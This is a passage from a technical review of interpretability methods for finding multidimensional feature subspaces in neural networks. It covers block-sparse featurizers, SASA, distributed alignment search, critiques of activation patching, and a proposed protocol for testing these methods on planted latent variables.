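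Levinson concludes that progress requires text in which the correct position in the simplex is known. The text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* nearly meets this requirement, because its hidden eight-state variable is known. Levinson searched only for simplices with up to seven corners, so the search would have to extend to at least eight. Running the pipeline on a second network from that study, trained on text without the variable, could show how often the pipeline finds a simplex that isn't there.

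## Can a dictionary of subspaces be learned directly?

An SAE's dictionary contains only single directions, so it has to break a plane into several of them. Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which Fel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, use small subspaces as dictionary entries, so nobody has to group latents afterwards. Each entry, called a block, has the same preset number of dimensions, b. A BSF reconstructs every activation from a few of its blocks. The blocks may overlap, so there can be many more of them than would fit at right angles.

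### From switches to a penalty

The model behind BSFs comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few low-dimensional shapes. Fel and colleagues add the assumption that each shape lies in a b-dimensional subspace. Let the rows of the matrix D_g be perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace g, and let z_g hold the b coordinates of the point in it. Then

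x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G + noise

where z_g is zero for every block that is off.

Suppose that each block is on with probability p, independently of the others, and that the point in an active block is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. The noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in every direction. For a given activation and dictionary, the most probable coordinates follow in four steps:

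1. A block that is off adds ln(1 − p) to the log-probability of the coordinates.
2. A block that is on adds ln p − ln V, because a uniform density over a volume V equals 1/V.
3. Turning a block on therefore lowers the log-probability by ln[(1 − p)V/p], wherever the point lies in the ball.
4. The noise lowers the log-probability by the squared error divided by 2σ².

Multiplying the total by −σ² and dropping constants gives the quantity to minimise:

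½ × squared error + λ × number of active blocks, with λ = σ² ln[(1 − p)V/p]

An active block adds λ to the penalty whether it uses one of its dimensions or all of them. An SAE's penalty applies to each direction separately, which is why it leads to tiling.

The coordinates z_g depend on an arbitrary choice of axes within the block. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the point they describe, so a rule for turning blocks on should depend only on the length, or norm, of z_g. The same reasoning rules out the ReLU that SAEs normally use, which would confine the points in a two-dimensional block to a quarter of the plane.

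Finding the best set of active blocks is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues offer three approximations. The vanilla BSF computes all coordinates with a learned linear map, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The Grassmannian BSF selects blocks in the same way, but it requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and computes coordinates by projecting the activation onto each block and multiplying by one learned scale. The group lasso BSF reduces the norm of each block's coordinates by a learned threshold and sets blocks with norms below the threshold to zero. For example, with a threshold of 1, the coordinates (3, 4), which have norm 5, become (2.4, 3.2), which have norm 4.

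### Four factors out of 128

Fel and colleagues tested the three variants on artificial activations with 128 known factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half the factors were lines and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Together the factors needed about 237 dimensions, so their subspaces had to overlap. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen factors.

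For each factor, the researchers picked the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence, then measured how well that block alone reproduced the factor's contribution. The three variants reached an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle given the true subspaces and which ones were active reached 0.99. A standard SAE reached about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per factor as the factor had dimensions.

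The same test shows how much depends on a method's assumptions. SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for language models, also divides its code into small groups. But it shrinks negative values before computing the groups' coordinates, and it selects groups across a whole batch of activations at once. The mixture of factor analysers (MFA) that Shafran and colleagues use assigns each activation to one local region. Fel and colleagues modified both methods to bring them closer to a BSF:

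| Method | What it adds up to rebuild an activation | R² as published | R² after modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | Points from several blocks | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | Points from several groups, with negative values shrunk | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| SAE | Several single directions | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | A weighted average over regions | 0.38 | 0.88 |

MFA may give weight to several regions, but the weights add up to one and represent uncertainty about which region is correct. If the weather contributes the vector (1, 0) and the mood contributes (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), but every weighted average of the two lies on the line between them. The modified version adds points from several of MFA's learned subspaces, so it no longer follows MFA's model of the data. Its score of 0.88 suggests that MFA had learned useful subspaces but combined them incorrectly.

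These scores are the best from a sweep of settings for each method. Fel and colleagues' example for the vanilla BSF allows exactly four active blocks, which is the true number of factors and would be unknown for a real network.

### Features that still split

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports nearly the same test with less tuning. A Grassmannian BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active, recovered features with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to at most 0.65.

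They then made some features tend to appear together. The BSF still scored 0.77, while the best score for grouped latents fell to 0.59. This is an advantage over methods that group latents by joint activity, which can mistake two related features for one. However, the test correlated only which features were present. It doesn't cover cases like the earlier chain example, where both factors are always present and their beliefs are correlated.

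The BSF often split a feature between two blocks, even without any correlation. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained it with ten random seeds. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, though some features split in other runs. The number of blocks made no difference, but allowing more active blocks made the splits worse. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split.

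The two blocks that share a feature tend to cover perpendicular directions of its subspace, unlike SAE latents that tile a shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs through training. The blocks in each pair began to specialise in the same feature at around the same time, grew more similar, then moved apart. The researchers suspect that each block learns mainly from the activations on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other, but they don't claim to understand the process fully.

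They used this pattern to design a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. The rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Each skip counts as a win for the accepted block. If the overlap between two blocks later passes a higher threshold, the block with more wins excludes the other whenever they compete from then on. On the correlated data, this rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds (the features' shapes) from 0.77 to 0.90.

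The rule might do harm in a network where superposition makes different factors share directions. In the artificial data, each feature's subspace spans random directions in a 128-dimensional space, so the subspaces of two features rarely overlap much.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried to mix blocks of one, two and three dimensions, since one size can't suit every feature. The usual rule selected the larger blocks too often because they had larger norms. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size gave the one-dimensional blocks too much of an advantage. Adding a penalty for each dimension also failed, as did using a penalty instead of a fixed number of active blocks. They calculated that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training didn't find it. Once a feature was in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have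 raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### How many dimensions does a visual concept use?

For a real network, there are no true factors to compare with, and reconstruction error can't determine the right block size because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The count covers the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks can save the most bits in the list. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. If the blocks are three-dimensional, the equivalent SAE has 48 active latents out of 24,576, and specifying them takes about 497 bits.

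They applied this to DINOv3, a vision model, and required an R² of 0.8, at which image classification from the activations hardly suffers. Grassmannian BSFs needed fewer bits than SAEs at every dictionary size and number of active entries, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best. But each SAE had only as many latents as the BSF had blocks, so the blocks must have saved bits by leaving a smaller error. For the vanilla BSF, the best block size was between one and three dimensions, and a BSF with one-dimensional blocks is just an SAE.

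Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block uses. They used stable rank, which is 1 if a block's points vary along a single line and b if they vary equally in all b directions. In DINOv3 the average stable rank settled between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

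However, the stable rank can be much lower than the number of dimensions a block uses. InceptionV1, an older vision model, has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and one 16-dimensional block captured all the angles together. As a curve rotates, the block's contribution traces loops that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each loop takes up two dimensions, so the block appears to use at least six. But at least 29.5% of the variance lies along one direction, so the stable rank on these images can't exceed about 3.4.

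Fel and colleagues also used DINOv3 to test the blocks against a known physical quantity. They rendered twelve objects while moving a simulated sun, then looked for blocks that followed the lighting. One block's activity closely tracked the brightness of all the objects, and another's tracked their shadows. They needed the lighting data to pick out these two blocks, but not to train the BSF.

### Groups of months and weekdays in language models

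Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea to language models. Their method, SASA, also keeps the groups with the largest norms, but adds a penalty on the singular values of each group's reconstruction map, which should shrink the dimensions a group doesn't need. The penalty worked only partly on artificial data with known subspaces. It reduced the effective dimension of groups that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 only to 4.2, while groups that matched eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

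The version of SASA trained for GPT-2 Small had 4,096 six-dimensional groups, 20 of them active at each token. To test whether one group holds a whole concept, the researchers picked the group that best detected weekday names and tried to predict which weekday it was from that group's coordinates. They repeated this for nine other families, such as months, colours and countries. Accuracy averaged 86.2%, compared with 68.9% when predicting from up to six latents of the best of three kinds of SAE.

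SASA did worse than the SAEs on two other measures. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, against 99.6% or more for the SAEs. Short written descriptions also predicted the activity of SASA's groups less accurately than the activity of SAE latents. This may be because a group covers several related things. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. It is unclear whether that is one factor or four that SASA has merged.

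In the larger model Mistral-7B, adding a vector from the month group raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. Adding random vectors or vectors from the weekday group raised it to at most 8.3%. In prompts where a month was likely to come next, removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability from 86.1% to 40.9%. The month group therefore has a strong effect on the output, but Mistral must also represent months elsewhere.

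Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA recovers a feature's subspace, but only when the activations contain a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere, and SASA is limited to one group at a time. Any search for factors would need the proof to extend to sums of features, which they leave open. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, and cite work on how language unfolds over time.

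### Steering robots

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies BSFs to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The study compares them with SAEs trained in the same way on about 52 million activations. In one test, a robot's instructions name one of two objects, and an edit to the activations has to make it reach for the other. The effect is the share of the change that results from swapping in all the relevant activations from a run with the other object as the target:

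| Edited activations | BSF blocks | Coordinates in those blocks | SAE latents | BSF effect | SAE effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 6.5 | 3.50 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 61.2 | 36.25 | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Token from which the model reads out its action | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The study emphasises that BSFs need fewer features, but each BSF block has three coordinates and each SAE latent has one. The SAE edits used fewer coordinates in all three cases. The results from complete robot runs are stronger evidence for blocks. When the noun was edited, the robot put the substitute object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials with BSF blocks and 75.0% with SAE latents.

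One block was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers retrained the model so that it did not learn from the segments where this block was active, which contained 1.38% of the training tokens. The retrained robot took much longer to reopen its gripper when someone closed it before a grasp. The study's table gives an increase from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds over 15 trials, while its text gives 1.9 to 14.3 seconds over five. The robot still completed all 20 of its ordinary trials. This experiment included no comparison with an SAE latent, so it shows that the block is useful but not that it had to be multidimensional.

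### Factors that are always present

Block sparsity suits alternative sources, because only a few of them are likely at any point in a text. If a network stores each source's belief scaled by that source's probability, as Ray and colleagues propose, the beliefs for the most probable sources tend to have the largest norms, and a BSF would keep them.

It suits the five-factor data much less well, because all five beliefs are present at every token. The ratio (1 − p)/p in the penalty's derivation is 31 if four of 128 factors are present at a time, but about 0.05 if a factor is present 95% of the time. As p approaches 1, λ becomes negative, so there is no longer a reason to limit the number of active blocks.

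If a BSF has five two-dimensional blocks and keeps all of them active, minimizing its training loss can't identify the factors, because any five mutually perpendicular planes that span the same ten dimensions reconstruct the activations equally well. A researcher would learn no more from the BSF than from PCA.

Keeping fewer blocks active than there are factors can be worse. Take the square from earlier, with two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1, and a dictionary of two perpendicular lines, only one of which may be active at a time. The mean squared error depends on where the lines lie:

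| | Lines along the factors' axes | Lines along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors always present | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Each factor zero 90% of the time | 0.0017 | 0.031 |

The true axes are clearly better for sparse factors. When factors are always present, training would favour the diagonals instead, because they halve the error by passing through the corners, where the activations are largest.

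With a preset block size, separate factors can also end up in the same block. The penalty counts active blocks, so it is lower when two factors that usually occur together share one. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw this in their artificial data, where a single three-dimensional block sometimes held three separate lines.

Real text may suit a BSF better than the five-factor data does. Until a diary contains some evidence about the weather, the belief about the weather stays at its starting value. A BSF can include that value in a constant offset and leave the weather block off until then. Beliefs could therefore be sparse even if the factors are always present. The number of active blocks would still vary from token to token, which a fixed k doesn't allow. The robot study partly avoids this problem by selecting the strongest blocks across a whole batch.

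Unlike NDM, BSFs don't force different blocks to be perpendicular, so perpendicular blocks could count as evidence for the Factored World Hypothesis. But the two halves of a split feature also end up nearly perpendicular, so a researcher would first have to rule out splitting.

None of these studies tests a BSF on factors that are always present. In the artificial data used by Fel and colleagues, and by Jerpelea and Ananthram, only four of 128 features are present at a time, and the language and robot models have no known beliefs to compare the results with. A direct test would be to train BSFs on the five-factor transformers of Shai and colleagues, using two-dimensional blocks and several random seeds. If the argument above is right, the BSFs will span the correct ten dimensions when all five blocks are active, but divide them differently from one seed to the next. Researchers could then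 run independent subspace analysis on those ten dimensions, since it doesn't need any of the beliefs to be absent.

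## How can a subspace be checked when the true factors are unknown?

Researchers often judge a subspace by how accurately it helps reconstruct the activations and by whether they can name what it contains, but neither test is enough. A small network described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows why. It turns a number x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first hidden number, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so it always equals x.

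The first hidden number always matches the input, so anyone inspecting it would label it "the input", but changing it has no effect on the output, which depends on x only through the third number. Reconstruction doesn't reveal this either, because the single direction (1, 0, 1) rebuilds every hidden vector exactly and gives the first and third numbers equal weight.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on predictions involving it. To show that a network uses a subspace, a researcher therefore has to change the activation there and observe the effect.

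### Distributed alignment search

The usual way to do this with labels is distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It tests a guess about the algorithm that a network has learned:

1. Write down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable may take up.
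3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if one variable had its value from the source.
4. Run both inputs through the network. Rotate the two activations, replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

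If R is the rotation and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the fourth step computes

h′ = R⁻¹ [ (I − D) R h_base + D R h_source ]

The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

One of their examples shows why the rotation matters. A network detects whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs yes if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with the first input of (1, 1) should change the output to yes. But copying over the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is still no. Undoing the rotation gives one coordinate per input, and copying the first coordinate before rotating back changes the output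 to yes.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS scored up to 100% for an algorithm that first checks whether each pair matches, while the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search scored 60%. For an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS scored at most 55%, close to chance. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on training data.

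A subspace can get a perfect score from DAS without representing the proposed factor. In a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". A second rotation then split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, which showed that the network had stored the two words rather than their relation. DAS could also raise its score on an untrained network if the hidden layer was much larger than the input, so a high score should be compared with scores from random networks.

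DAS requires a search over subspace sizes. The method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the subspace boundaries instead. Both methods need the right answer for every swap, but a researcher can use the same swaps to check a subspace that an unsupervised method has found.

### Meaning and spelling in Llama-2

Labelled methods have found some broad divisions in language models. Llama-2-7b has attention heads that copy the exact tokens of earlier words and others, called concept heads, that copy their meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identified concept heads by their ability to copy concepts that span several tokens. What each head copies depends on a fixed matrix. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed the matrices of 80 concept heads and multiplied activations by the sum, which should preserve mainly a word's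 meaning.

Another test was to do calculations such as Athens − Greece + China and check whether the nearest word in the test set was Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the concept matrix and 47% with raw activations. A matrix built from token heads did better on spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both matrices use all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, but keeping only the strongest 256 did not reduce accuracy.

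This is good evidence that meaning and spelling are easier to work with separately. It is weaker evidence for two factors in the sense of the Factored World Hypothesis, because Feucht and colleagues didn't measure the angle between the two subspaces, and they tested arithmetic on activations without patching the results back into the model. The division is also imperfect, since arithmetic on noun plurals worked in both subspaces, perhaps because a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling.

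### The dormant pathway

Patching has a weakness of its own, which Makelov and colleagues built their three-number network to show. To patch a base activation along a direction v of length one, they add just enough of v to give it the source's position along v:

h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Take x = −1 as the base and x = 1 as the source. The first two hidden numbers are (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. The diagonal direction between them is v = (1, 1)/√2. Along v, the base is at −0.707 and the source at 0.707, so the patch adds 1.414 × v = (1, 1), and the two numbers become (0, 1). The second number is normally always zero, but the output depends on it:

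| Direction patched | Hidden vector afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second number | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Diagonal between the first two | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Third number | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal has the same effect as patching the third number, although the network never uses the diagonal to carry x. The patch works because the diagonal combines a direction that varies without affecting the output and a second direction that never varies but would affect the output if it did. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant.

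They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to look for the order of the two names among the 3,072 neurons of layer 8. These neurons feed into a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that it preferred the wrong name on average:

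| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all the neurons had no useful effect, but replacing a single direction among them removed almost half the preference. Removing the part of that direction that should not matter eliminated most of this effect. In the same test, the direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect, which was still 127.5%.

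### The reply, and what it leaves open

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would reject even the third number in the toy network, which plainly carries x. The part of that number's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this part alone keeps only 20% of the effect.

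That figure depends on using the part at its reduced length. The definition of patching requires rescaling the part to length one, which gives the hidden vector (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and an output of 1, the full effect. So the third number passes the test. The diagonal passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

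Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider a direction that flips 4% of answers a failure to find anything, since DAS reached 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping answers by itself. In an experiment on factual knowledge, they also learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this risks overfitting, and call for many training examples and separate test examples.

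Huang and Hahn address this problem for NDM. They patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and also check the blocks by reading examples. They mainly argue that NDM looks for independent blocks rather than large effects. In the toy example, the positions of (x, 0) along the two diagonals are both x/√2, up to sign, so each determines the other and NDM would avoid that split. The argument is convincing for the toy example but applies less well to blocks that remain dependent. NDM's scores also come from settings that Huang and Hahn chose by their patching effects.

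More broadly, patching can create activations that never occur naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this for three common techniques, including a version of DAS. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce points outside most shapes other than a box lined up with the coordinate axes.

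Swapping correctly separated independent factors between contexts should not create unfamiliar activations, because every combination of their values can occur. But a swap can create them when beliefs about the factors are correlated. In the earlier chain example, factor 1 is certainly in U after token A, and factor 2 is in U with probability 3/5 after token D. No single token produces both beliefs, so a swap between these contexts creates an unfamiliar activation even if the subspaces are correct. Grant and colleagues consider such activations harmless if they don't affect later computation and harmful if they trigger hidden pathways, though this also depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

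### A hidden variable in readable text

None of these tests can compare a subspace with the correct belief, because nobody knows the correct beliefs for ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea avoids this problem by adding a known variable. Jerpelea used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. The hidden variable is the active direction, which stays the same at each token with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight.

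The resulting text is readable but slightly odd. One passage about a computer game attributes a remark to "L3 urea". Jerpelea can calculate how likely Gemma is to write each token in each of the eight states, so the HMM update rule gives the exact belief of an ideal observer. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and fit a linear regression from its activations to these beliefs.

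On held-out documents, the regression reached an R² of 0.49 in the best layer. Its most likely state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. A network trained on text without the variable did much worse. But a second control, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state at random, reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the states, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the network learned how they follow one another. Consistent with this, the original network and the second control did equally well on text before the first change of state, where knowing that the states form a ring gives no advantage.

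Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranges the states themselves in a ring, using only activations from before the first change. The best plane for a ring in the right order captured 38% of the variance among the eight average activations, more than the best plane for any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The network does arrange the states in a ring, but only weakly, since the average over all orders is 2/7, or about 29%.

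The study includes no interventions and plants only one variable, so it can't show whether a network separates several variables. Its method is the most useful part here because it could be used to plant several at once.

### Steering along a curve

Two studies from 2026 changed a model's belief and observed the effect on its output. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions came to match the distribution's mean and spread. Varying the mean with the spread held fixed moved the activations along a curve. Varying the spread moved them along a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

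They then tried to move the model's mean from 300 to 500, using activations for means of 300 and 700 with the spread fixed at 100. Moving halfway along the straight line between them also made the predicted spread much larger. Following the curve changed the mean and largely preserved the spread. This is close to the test that factor subspaces need, in which one belief changes and another stays the same. However, the researchers needed the known means to draw the curve.

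The straight line may be a natural path between two means, because points along it could represent uncertainty about which mean is correct. An observer who thinks the mean is equally likely to be 300 or 700, with a standard deviation of 100 in either case, would predict a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. If the predictions halfway along the line have two peaks, the model may be representing this uncertainty. For HMM beliefs stored in a triangle, every point on a straight line between two beliefs is also a valid belief.

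The mean and spread don't seem to be fully separate, either. In a factored layout, the activation for any combination of the two would be the sum of one part for the mean and one for the spread. Such sums fit the activations well near the middle of the tested range, but poorly where both mean and spread were extreme.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths through Llama-3.1-8B's representations of weekdays, months, letters and ages. The model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve from Monday to Thursday, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Distances along the curve also matched differences in the output better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53 for months. These tests show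 that the shape of a representation affects the output, but each involves only one variable.

### A test protocol

Together, these studies suggest a test that no unsupervised method has yet passed:

1. **Use known factors in realistic text.** Plant two or more variables in the same documents and train a small transformer on them. Two variables with three states each require nine probability calculations per token for the ideal observer. Steering along two directions at once may also link the beliefs, so researchers should report their total correlation.
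2. **Fix the settings before looking at the labels.** Choose the layer, block sizes and penalties by a rule that uses only activations, or tune them on one planted variable and test on others.
3. **Include null and random subspaces.** Run the whole method on a network trained without the planted variables, and compare its real output with random subspaces of the same size and variance. If a subspace is no better than chance, it will still beat three random ones a quarter of the time, but it will beat 99 only 1% of the time.
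4. **Check agreement across seeds.** Repeat the search from different starting points and measure the overlap between the resulting subspaces, relative to the overlap expected by chance.
5. **Predict beliefs in held-out contexts.** Each subspace should predict one factor well, and predict the others no better than the correlation between the beliefs allows. It should also do better than the current token alone.
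6. **Patch one factor and measure all of them.** Swap one subspace between two contexts, and compare the output with the ideal observer's forecast after the same swap, as Ehrlich and colleagues did in small networks. Researchers should also report how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

The table shows how far published results for the main methods had met these conditions by early December 2026. A dash means no result was found.

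| Condition | NDM | Clustered SAE latents | Block-sparse featurizers | Mixture of factor analysers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known factors in realistic text | Partly: known circuits in GPT-2 | No: artificial tokens | No: artificial activations | Partly: labelled facts about real entities |
| Settings fixed before labels | No | Apparently not | No | No: labels guided the edits |
| Null and random subspaces | Random rotations, no null network | Three random clusters | Random vectors in one steering test | – |
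| Agreement across seeds | – | – | Tested: features often split | – |
| Held-out prediction of beliefs | – | Yes, on artificial data | – | – |
| Patching one factor alone | Partly: memory and context | Partly: weekdays | Partly: a robot's target object | Partly: with labels |

The entries in the last row differ in strictness. Huang and Hahn measured the effects of each NDM block on both memory and copying, while the weekday and robot tests mainly measured whether the intended change occurred. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the edit left other factors unchanged.
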